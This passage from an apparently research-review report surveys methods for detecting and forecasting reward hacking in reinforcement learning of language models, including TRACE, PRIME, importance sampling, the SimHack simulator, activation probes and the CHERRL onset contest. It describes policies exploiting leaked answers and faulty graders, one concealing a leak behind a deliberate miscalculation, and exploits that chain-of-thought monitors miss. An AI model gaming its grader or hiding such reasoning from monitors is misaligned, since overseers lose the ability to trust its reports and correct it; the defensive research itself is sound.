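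The trend in these flags can still be useful. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's methods. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored as training went on, though the increase varied between datasets. But a policy can reason about its grader without exploiting it, and a general misalignment flag may concern a different problem. To find an onset, a developer would need flags for the particular exploit, an estimate of the monitor's errors and a threshold.

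Training a policy against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore leaves the reward of a flagged rollout unchanged and keeps the rollout in training. As a result, training keeps reinforcing the exploit until somebody repairs the grader. In the growth model with k = 0.02, developers would have about 110 steps to respond to a flag raised when the exploit appears in 10% of rollouts before it reaches 50%.

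Developers can also grade the reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs in which OpenAI's graders could see the models' reasoning, and notes that Anthropic has made the same error. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A developer should check exactly what text the grader receives before trusting a monitor.

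### How TRACE measures reasoning effort

A monitor can only flag what the policy writes, and some exploits give the policy almost nothing to write about. Early exploits may come with no exploit-related reasoning, and the warning signal of Beigi and colleagues instead uses the policy's answers to direct questions. Wang and colleagues produced a clear case by leaking the answers to mathematics problems, putting each answer at the start of its prompt, where it looked like a problem number.

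One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain rules. The trained policy gave a plausible argument and concluded that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is actually 96, but the policy had miscalculated to match the leaked answer of 48, without mentioning the leak.

TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, tests for this directly. (An unrelated benchmark has the same name.) Wang and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The idea is that an exploit is usually easier than the task, so a policy that exploits the grader can earn its reward after very little reasoning, however much it goes on to write. The method has four steps:

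1. Take a finished rollout and cut its reasoning short at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text.
2. At each cut, make the policy answer at once. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sample five answers.
3. Score these answers with the training grader and take the mean.
4. Plot the mean reward against the share of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve (the AUC in the name).

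The area runs from 0 to 1. With cuts at every quarter, a developer can approximate it by adding half the first reward, the three middle rewards and half the last, then dividing by 4. The rewards below are invented.

| Rollout | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Exploit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
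| Honest, easy problem | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

When the full reasoning earns a reward of 1 and the curve never falls, one minus the area is the average share of the reasoning that the policy needs to earn the reward. This share is 72.5% for the honest attempt at a hard problem, but only 10% for the exploit. TRACE flags a rollout whose area is above the model's average before training. If that average were 0.35, TRACE would pass the honest attempt at the hard problem and flag the exploit. It would also flag the honest solution to the easy problem, which is a serious weakness of the method.

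TRACE uses only the policy and the training grader, so it needs no gold score or second model. It does take more computing, because five answers at each of five cuts add 25 short responses per rollout. A developer would probably run it on only a sample of rollouts at each checkpoint.

### TRACE compared with chain-of-thought monitors

Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of exploit in mathematics and two in programming. In mathematics, they either leaked the answers or used a grader that accepted any negative number. In programming, they either put a solution in the prompt and asked the model not to use it, and to admit cheating if it did, or used a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else". They trained small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, using a method related to GRPO.

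The researchers labeled exploits of a leaked answer by replacing the answer with a wrong one and checking whether the policy then failed. To label exploits of a faulty grader, they removed the fault and graded the response again. The monitors read the same responses. They were Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers received some problems with leaks and some without. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data was exploitable (a quarter for leaked answers), TRACE's score quickly rose above 0.8 once exploitation began and stayed above the monitor's.

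If half the responses in a test are exploits, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67, so the monitor's 0.7 on mathematics may not reflect much skill. An F1 of 0.6 on programming is far better than the monitor's score there, but it is not good. If precision and recall were equal, four in ten flags would be wrong and four in ten exploits would be missed.

The grader that accepted negative numbers is an example of where TRACE has the advantage. The policy worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so there was almost nothing for the monitor to flag. When cut off early, the policy still gave negative answers, and the faulty grader rewarded them.

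TRACE compares less favourably with the monitor when the exploit requires some reasoning. Wang and colleagues also disguised leaked answers as small calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The policy took longer to learn this exploit and had to work out the sum in its reasoning, where the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it. The same monitor missed answers that the policy could copy directly. A monitor is therefore most useful against exploits that the policy has to work out, while TRACE is most useful against exploits that need little reasoning. Neither helps if the policy stops reasoning, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model did when any program containing "else" would pass.

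The score's trend over training matters more for dating an onset than its accuracy on single rollouts. In the mathematics runs, the average TRACE score rose sharply as the policy began to exploit the leaked answers and stayed flat in a matched run without leaks. Response length and KL divergence followed similar paths in both runs, so they did not help detect the exploitation. With GRPO, the clean run's score fell, which widened the difference.

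The researchers had planted these exploits, and a single trick worked on many tasks in these runs. Real exploits may be subtler or need several steps. The monitors also received general instructions to look for shortcuts, and more specific instructions or a newer model might have improved their detection.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for an unknown exploit. They sorted rollouts into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but failed when a chain-of-thought monitor had formed the groups. This is a sensible way to narrow down what people have to read. But the researchers had told the model that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the prompt, which revealed most of the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method can find an exploit nobody suspects.

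### False alarms on easy tasks

TRACE treats early success as a sign of exploitation, but a policy can also succeed early because the task is easy for it. The honest solution to the easy problem in the table scores 0.975, higher than the exploit. If the policy knows the answer before it starts reasoning, the area under the curve can't distinguish an honest solution from an exploit. Wang and colleagues kept only hard problems for their mathematics experiments, so they tested the method where this kind of false alarm is least likely.

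Comparing the TRACE score with the model's score before training only partly helps. Because the threshold is an average, some of the original model's honest responses will exceed it. Training is also supposed to make tasks easier for the model. A problem that once took a page of working may later take two lines, and its TRACE score will rise even though the model is solving it honestly.

Overthinking has the same effect. Suppose a policy finds the answer after 600 tokens and stops at 800. It could have answered correctly after 75% of its reasoning, so the area is about 0.25. If it later learns to spend another 600 tokens checking its work, it finds the answer after only 43% of its reasoning, and the area rises to about 0.57 even though the solution is the same. Response length often grows in training for reasons other than exploitation, so a developer should look at length and TRACE score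 together.

Tasks with few possible answers also cause trouble. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses earns an average reward of 0.25 without any reasoning. Wang and colleagues observed that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they were guessing among the candidate answers. Such guessing is arguably a kind of exploitation, but it isn't the leaked answer or faulty grader that a developer would look for after a flag.

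These false alarms may become more common as models improve. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that, with reasoning switched off, the model could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tasks that took the 3-billion-parameter model real effort would be easy for such a model, leaving TRACE little effort to measure.

Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the inflation on questions with no known exploit and raising the threshold to match, though they did not test this. These questions would have to be about as hard for the policy as the suspect ones. If scores rise equally on both sets, the likely cause is overthinking or real learning, while a rise only on the suspect questions suggests a cause in those questions or their grader.

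A developer can then confirm the suspicion by changing the shortcut. Regrading the answers is enough when the grader is at fault, but it fails for leaked answers, because the copied answer is correct and even a trustworthy grader of final answers will accept it. If the developer replaces the leaked answer with a wrong one, a policy that copies will give the wrong answer, while one that solves the problem will still get it right.

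## Can exploitation be forecast before the curves move?

The signals covered so far appear once a policy is exploiting its grader, even if only in a small share of rollouts. A forecast has to use something that changes before the exploit share does, or facts that developers know before training starts. Researchers have tried asking the policy about exploits, estimating the frequency of exploits too rare to observe, and simulating the whole run in advance. All three methods work to some degree, but so far they require developers to know which exploits to look for.

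### Questions about a fixed solution

Beigi and colleagues start from the idea that a policy has to learn something about its grader before it can exploit the grader often. They call the ability it needs Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME). PRIME consists of judging whether a solution does the task, predicting whether the grader would accept it, and explaining how a solution could pass without doing the task.

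Their experiments use competitive programming problems. The training reward is the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, while the gold score comes from the complete suite. Programs can also exploit the training grader in three known ways. They can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test can fail, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The researchers trained seven open models with GRPO on about 3,200 problems and did most of their analysis on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

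At each checkpoint, the policy receives the same set of problems and solutions and answers three questions about each solution: whether it correctly solves the problem, whether a limited grader would probably accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite failing the task. The policy receives no tests or scores, and two other language models rate its answers from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never change, any change in the answers comes from the policy. A chain-of-thought monitor lacks this advantage because it reads whatever the policy writes during training.

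Of the three abilities, judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold first, near step 27, followed by making predictions about the grader near step 47 and explaining exploits near step 103. Explaining exploits, the ability most specific to exploitation, appeared about 60 steps before sustained exploitation began, but only at about the time the gold pass rate peaked.

The policy learned to give clear verdicts on correctness well before it got the verdicts on exploits right, so the early rise in correctness judgements means less than it seems to. Raters are instructed to give high marks for a clear, reasoned verdict, but they can't see whether it is right. At step 40, when the rating for this ability had already crossed its threshold, the policy still treated 82% of a fixed set of exploiting solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74%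 of cases the policy acknowledged that the output was wrong.

About a third of the policy's ability to explain exploits, as measured by direct questions, was missing from the chain of thought it wrote during training.

### How well the answers forecast exploitation

Beigi and colleagues turn the answers into a forecast using only the exploiting solutions in the fixed set. The PRIME score is the share of these solutions for which all three answers rate at least 4. If the set contained 200 exploiting solutions and the policy met this standard on 70, its score would be 0.35.

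Sustained exploitation was more than 60 steps away when the score was about 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 steps away at 0.55. Because the score and the exploit share both rise during training, this pattern doesn't show that the score adds information beyond the current exploit share. To test that, the researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current score and exploit share. The table gives each group's exploit share 20 steps later.

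| PRIME score now | Exploit share now: under 5% | 5–15% | 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with few exploits and a high score went on to exploit more than checkpoints with many exploits and a low score (37% against 25%). This is the best evidence that the questions add information beyond the exploit share. It is weaker than the number of checkpoints suggests, because neighbouring checkpoints of a run resemble each other. The paper also calls the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the threshold's 40-step lead does not test an alarm level fixed in advance.

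The PRIME score measures what a policy can do, which may differ from what it does. At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with different graders. When the gold score became the reward, the exploit share fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. It also stayed there when they blocked all three known holes. An alarm based on the PRIME score would have kept sounding in both cases.

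Such an alarm would still have had some value. After 80 steps of training on the gold score, the researchers brought back the flawed grader, and exploitation returned to 25% of rollouts in 22 steps. Reaching that level from the start of training had taken 164 steps. Part of the difference may be that the exploit share restarted from 3% instead of near zero. In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three holes, and the policy moved to the one that remained. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

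A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a PRIME score of 0.82 and exploited the grader in 48% of rollouts, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower score, 0.78, but exploited it in 65%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.10 and exploited it in 8%. Explaining an exploit depends partly on reading code well, and the question about mechanisms is a hint that an exploit may exist. A stronger model might therefore score highly before training begins, leaving the score little room to rise as a warning.

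### Estimating exploits too rare to count

A more direct approach is to measure the exploit share while it is still tiny. But if a policy exploits its grader once in a million rollouts, developers would need millions of rollouts to see it. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to get around this with importance sampling, which samples from a source where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the difference.

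The researchers write the opening words of the policy's reasoning, let the policy continue from there, and check whether the result exploits the grader. Each exploit then counts according to how likely the policy was to write that opening by itself:

estimated exploit share = average of [E × p ÷ q]

Here E is 1 if the rollout exploits the grader and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability that the policy would write the opening, and q is the probability that the source of the openings would write it.

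Suppose the policy opens with "I could skip the tests" once in a million rollouts, and then exploits the grader 40% of the time. The source writes this opening once in a hundred. Among 1,000 openings from the source, about 10 will be this one, and about 4 of those will lead to exploits. Each exploit is weighted by the policy's probability of writing the opening divided by the source's, which is 0.0001, so the estimate is 4 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 in a million. This is the correct rate for this route, and estimating it took 1,000 rollouts instead of several million.

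Suppose the policy also exploits the grader in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, after an ordinary opening that the source almost never writes. Those 1,000 samples will probably contain no such case, so the estimate will stay at 0.4 in a million, about 250 times too low.

A good source must therefore produce openings that lead to exploits and that the policy could plausibly have written. EleutherAI's method, reasoning interpolation, fine-tunes a copy of the policy on problems paired with exploiting solutions, with no reasoning in between. When the copy is then allowed to reason, it tends toward exploits but keeps much of the original policy's style. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 0.5% of the time, and the policy was also much less likely to have written them.

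EleutherAI tested the method on coding problems with many kinds of planted exploit, each with a grader vulnerable to that exploit alone. An earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports that Qwen 3 models learned these exploits very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for them. EleutherAI therefore switched to GPT-OSS-20B and trained it directly on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning. It sampled up to 64 ordinary rollouts per problem to measure the true exploit share.

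| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit share | Measured exploit share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by factors of roughly 100 to 100,000. They were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured share rose by half. Late in training, the estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability, though by then developers could count exploits directly.

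The early exploits explain much of the failure. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Such words were absent for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and only 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. A word search will miss workarounds described in other terms, but the change is large. Most early exploits seem to have arisen by accident from ordinary reasoning, so openings that steer toward deliberate cheating did not reproduce the way they usually arose.

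The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a slope to the first few estimates and used it to predict whether the exploit would ever exceed 10% of rollouts. Of the 16 cases, the six that passed 10% all had steeper slopes than the ten that didn't. When Claude wrote the openings, ranking the cases by slope was no better than chance.

EleutherAI itself considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. Within the exploit-trained model, it had to separate six exploits that became common from two that didn't, and a random ranking has a 1 in 28 chance of doing that. The copy that supplied the openings had also been trained on the kinds of exploit it helped to forecast, but a developer would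 have no examples of an undiscovered exploit to train on.

### Simulating a run before it starts

PRIME and importance sampling need checkpoints from the run in question. SimHack, the simulator by Deng and colleagues, needs only the starting model and records of earlier runs. It predicts when at least half of rollouts will exploit the grader under a given training recipe, which consists of a starting model, an order of prompts and settings such as the learning rate.

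The growth model of exploit share treats all tasks alike. SimHack instead tracks each training prompt separately, and stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, exploit the grader or do something else. A simulated step works as follows:

1. The recipe determines which prompts come up and how many rollouts each receives.
2. The simulator draws the outcomes of those rollouts at random from the stored probabilities.
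3. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those that did not come up.

The update has this form:

new state ∝ α × old state + β

The sampled outcomes determine both α and β. α strengthens or weakens tendencies a prompt already has, while β adds new ones, so an exploit rewarded on one prompt can become more likely on another. The simulator makes these changes on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, if a prompt starts with 10% correct rollouts, 1% exploits and 89% other outcomes, adding 1 to the log-odds of exploiting raises its exploit share to about 2.7%.

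Li, Pandey and Chen show why influence between prompts matters in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had a different acceptable wrong answer, because each wrong answer lost reward on all the other problems. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the grader's error rate was identical, but the share ended at 16% on average and varied widely between runs. So an exploit that works everywhere, such as overwriting the tests, is more dangerous than an equal number of unrelated grading errors.

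Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 of the runs, the policy could write its own test function. In the other 20, it could pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when exploitation would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with each of eight recipes. They compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

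The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator put all eight recipes in the right order. With only eight recipes, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.4.

The recipe with the lowest learning rate also makes the average error look better than it should. Its error was exactly zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached the threshold, and the researchers recorded the onset of such runs as the final step. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%, which is still good for a forecast made before training.

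Five real runs of each recipe predicted the other five less accurately than SimHack did, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. However, this comparison favors SimHack, because any unusually late runs in one group of five are missing from the other, which pushes the two medians apart. SimHack also had almost no advantage in predicting the early onsets that would most concern a cautious developer. Its error score for the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the threshold was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs.

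The ten small reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time in total, compared with 49 hours for a single run of the larger model, so the method could save GPU time overall after three candidate recipes. This comparison excludes the compute used to measure the starting probabilities, which involved sampling each of 992 problems 1,024 times. That produced about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model at the default batch size, although sampling alone takes less compute than training.

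How often the starting model exploits the grader is not enough to predict the onset when the model and training recipe differ between runs. In these experiments, a policy with a higher initial exploit share sometimes took much longer to reach the threshold than one that rarely exploited the grader at first. Prime Intellect found that the use of rarer planted words rose later, but that experiment kept the model and training recipe the same.

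The number of rollouts per prompt is one of the settings that can affect when exploitation begins. If a policy exploits the grader in 0.1% of attempts at a problem, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing an exploit, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that larger groups could make exploitation start earlier.

Tests so far cover only two loopholes and two small models, trained with thinking mode switched off. SimHack also needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts, with every rollout labelled, so it can't forecast an exploit that didn't appear in those runs.

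### Task order, difficulty and spare capacity

Simulation takes little enough compute to compare many ways of ordering the same tasks. Deng and colleagues designed orders to delay exploitation, chose four using SimHack, and then used them in real training runs. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Before the onset, the policies also solved more problems honestly, a relative gain of 4.7%. These improvements can't be attributed entirely to the simulator, because people designed the orders it was used to choose from.

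One of the standard orders went from easy problems to hard ones, which many developers use because it helps models learn. Exploitation began earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that it concentrates hard problems late in the run, where correct solutions are rare and compete little with the exploit.

This fits poorly with the idea that exploitation comes from spare capacity. If that were true, exploitation should be more common on easy tasks than on hard ones, because a policy that has mastered its tasks can gain more reward only by exploiting the grader. Prime Intellect tested tasks at both ends of the difficulty range in the experiment that secretly rewarded the word "silver" alongside a set of writing instructions.

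| Reward for following the instructions | Course of that reward | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if every instruction is met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Paid for the easiest instruction alone | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Paid if any one instruction is met | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all instructions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
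| Average over seven instructions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread faster on the mastered tasks than on those where the policy could still improve, though not as fast as on the almost impossible one. Prime Intellect concludes that the less the honest task influences training, the more the exploit does. But it reports only one figure for each setting, and onset varied considerably by chance across Deng and colleagues' repeated runs. The differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is probably real. Prime Intellect also argues that a larger model exploited the reward more slowly because it had more honest progress to make. Without added instructions about the exploit, however, the larger model took 66 steps and the smaller one 64.

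In GRPO, reward differences from the honest task can weaken the training signal for an exploit, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of reward within the group. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains the secret word and gains 0.2 in reward. If the responses are otherwise equal, its advantage is about +3.9. If performance on the honest task also gives the rest of the reward a standard deviation of 0.2, the word's average advantage drops to about +0.9. Those honest differences disappear when the model fails the task every time or solves it every time.

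Mastering a task makes exploitation more likely only if the exploit still earns extra reward. Prime Intellect added its secret reward on top of the task reward. A judge might similarly give extra credit for headings in an answer that is already correct. A test suite that only passes or fails a program gives no such bonus, so exploitation is more likely there on hard tasks.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple rule for when low success favours an exploit. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this. The answer "correct" always pays, so for a buggy function it is an exploit. If the exploit pays b, a valid failing input pays r, and the model finds one with probability p, then honest attempts earn more on average when this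 is true:

p × r ÷ b > 1

One of their coding models had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With r = 1, an exploit with a reward of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.47, so honesty should survive. A reward of 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.82, so honesty should collapse. They tested the rule on seven combinations of model and task, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Runs with a ratio slightly below 1 could sometimes recover, because training raised p before the exploit crowded out honest attempts.

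They also recorded a forecast before three runs with a ratio of 0.92, giving each a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None recovered, which is consistent with the forecast, but three runs are too few to show whether the probabilities were accurate. The rule also assumes that the policy uses the exploit from the start, so it doesn't predict how long a policy will take to discover one.

Hard problems lower p and so favor the exploit, which supports the explanation by Deng and colleagues. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a high reward for honest work, then cut the reward to a ratio of 0.92 for the original model. It stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, whereas the same model trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Building skill first helped here, which seems to conflict with that explanation because easy-to-hard ordering also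 builds skill first. The difference may be that they kept task difficulty constant and changed only the reward, so the skill applied directly to the later stage. Skill at easy problems may not raise p enough on hard ones.

Models that have finished training show the same effect of difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models exploitable versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle at five levels of difficulty, and most cheated more as the games got harder. These results suggest that spare capacity is at most part of the cause. The amount of reward a policy can still gain by honest means matters more, and hard tasks can reduce that amount just as easy ones can.

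### Signals inside the networks

Several methods look for warnings in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a special reward model that discards information irrelevant to human preferences. Its Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's responses stray from their usual clusters inside that reward model, and it jumps when overoptimisation begins. The index doesn't work with ordinary reward models. A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures the share of responses that are statistical outliers and tests the underlying pattern on four models and 15 datasets. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks the drop in signal strength across the policy's final layer. This drop grows throughout reinforcement learning, and only an excessive increase marks exploitation, so developers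 must first learn what is normal for their run.

Activation monitors, like OpenAI's activation probes, look for signs of exploitation in a model's internal activations. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested one on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 on versions fine-tuned partly or wholly on examples of exploitation. The signal was strongest early in one model's reasoning and late in another's. Because the models were fine-tuned, the results don't show how early the monitor would detect exploitation during reinforcement learning.

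Beigi and colleagues tracked activations through such training. Each of the three PRIME abilities became detectable in the activations four to seven steps before it crossed the threshold in the policy's answers. However, they built their detectors from the model at step 200, after exploitation had become common, so they could see the early signal only in hindsight. Developers might be able to reuse the detectors in a later run of the same model.

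A signal that tracks difficulty can be built without examples of exploits. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built one by comparing a model's activations on stories about everyday tasks going well and going badly. On coding tasks with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B's "going badly" signal rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with the tests. On one task, moderately suppressing the signal cut cheating from 97% of attempts to 39%. A fixed threshold wouldn't work as an alarm, because 73% of the attempts without cheating also reached the level at which the model cheated in others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. These results come from finished models working on single tasks, and nobody has yet shown that the average signal rises during training before exploitation begins.

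## How often do the alarms miss, come late or sound falsely?

To measure how often an alarm errs, researchers need training runs with a known onset of exploitation and runs with no exploitation at all. Ordinary runs seldom provide either. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which they plant a known weakness in the grader, and held a contest for detectors that date the onset from training logs. The best detector came within a few steps of the true onset in most runs. But the contest included no runs without exploitation, so it didn't measure how often detectors raise false alarms on such runs. Other studies measured false alarms on single responses, and their figures imply that a monitor that checks a run many times will often raise at least one false alarm.

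### A judge with a planted bias

CHERRL grades each response with two judges. A clean judge scores it against a rubric, and a biased judge checks only whether it contains one particular feature. The policy then receives this reward:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the biased judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A response with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it contains the feature. Because the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, they can see how much of a rise in reward comes from the feature. They also graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

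Wang, Hao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. On both, they tested bonuses for four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a rigid three-part format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were warm closings in instruction following and the rigid format in medical answers, which the researchers suggest were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

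Exploitation substantially hurt performance. On a separate test of instruction following, a policy trained with only the clean judge scored 33.3, while one that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7. The corresponding medical scores were 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction tasks scored 10.5 and the clean one scored 8.5. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

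### Why one onset spans steps 301 to 443

Wang, Hao and colleagues track the gap between the average proxy reward and the average clean score, along with the feature's prevalence among responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. They smooth both measures over five steps and date the onset to the first step at which both pass their thresholds.

Since no threshold is obviously right, they try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The 12 pairs of thresholds give 12 candidate onsets. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

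| Tasks and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, rigid format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

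In most of these runs, the choice of thresholds hardly affects the onset step. The medical run rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free", and their prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so it passed every threshold at almost the same time. The rigid format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, which spread the candidate onset steps over 142 steps. Because that rise was so gradual, choosing any single onset step for it is partly arbitrary. The format was also harder for Qwen3-4B to produce. When prompted for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

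The rule for dating the reference onset also ignores true quality, although the researchers' general definition of hacking requires true quality to be flat or falling. Because the bonus adds either 0.5 or nothing, the gap is just half the share of responses that contain the feature, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of them do.

The size of the bonus can also shift the reference onset. The rigid format reached 20% of high-scoring responses between steps 169 and 171 whether the bonus for using it was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. But the reference onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262 as the bonus grew, probably because a larger bonus produces the same gap with fewer responses.

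### Biases that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table measures how the feature related to quality during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful responses and 11% of unsuccessful ones contained the feature, the ratio would be about 2.

Policies tended to discover features with a high ratio sooner, plausibly because training reinforces everything in a good response, so a feature that often appears in good responses becomes more common. Self-praise appeared more often in poor responses and took more than 450 steps to become common.

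The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The ratio is also unstable. Over the first 30 steps it was 1.01 for the rigid format and 0.78 for the medical closing phrases, which reverses their order, even though the format took 210 steps longer to emerge. Wang, Hao and colleagues also don't separate this effect from that of starting frequency, which is their own explanation for the lack of exploitation in the other two settings.

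### Dating the onset from logs

In the contest, each detector received the log of a finished run without the clean score or the bonus. It had to infer the exploit and its onset from the prompts, the responses and, in most cases, the overall proxy reward.

The researchers built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that can read responses from any step, count patterns, run Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. It usually compares early and late responses, picks out a suspicious feature, and measures how common that feature is at steps in between until it finds where it starts to become more common. The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested a chain-of-thought monitor that reads three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

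| Detector | Total error, in steps | Total distance outside the intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 |
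| Fixed monitor with proxy reward | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 |

A total error of 120 steps over six runs is an average of 20 per run. Guessing the same step every time would have given a total error of at least 964, and all the agents did better than that. The best agent's largest error, 82 steps, came in the run with the rigid format, where its answer of 383 was well inside the interval.

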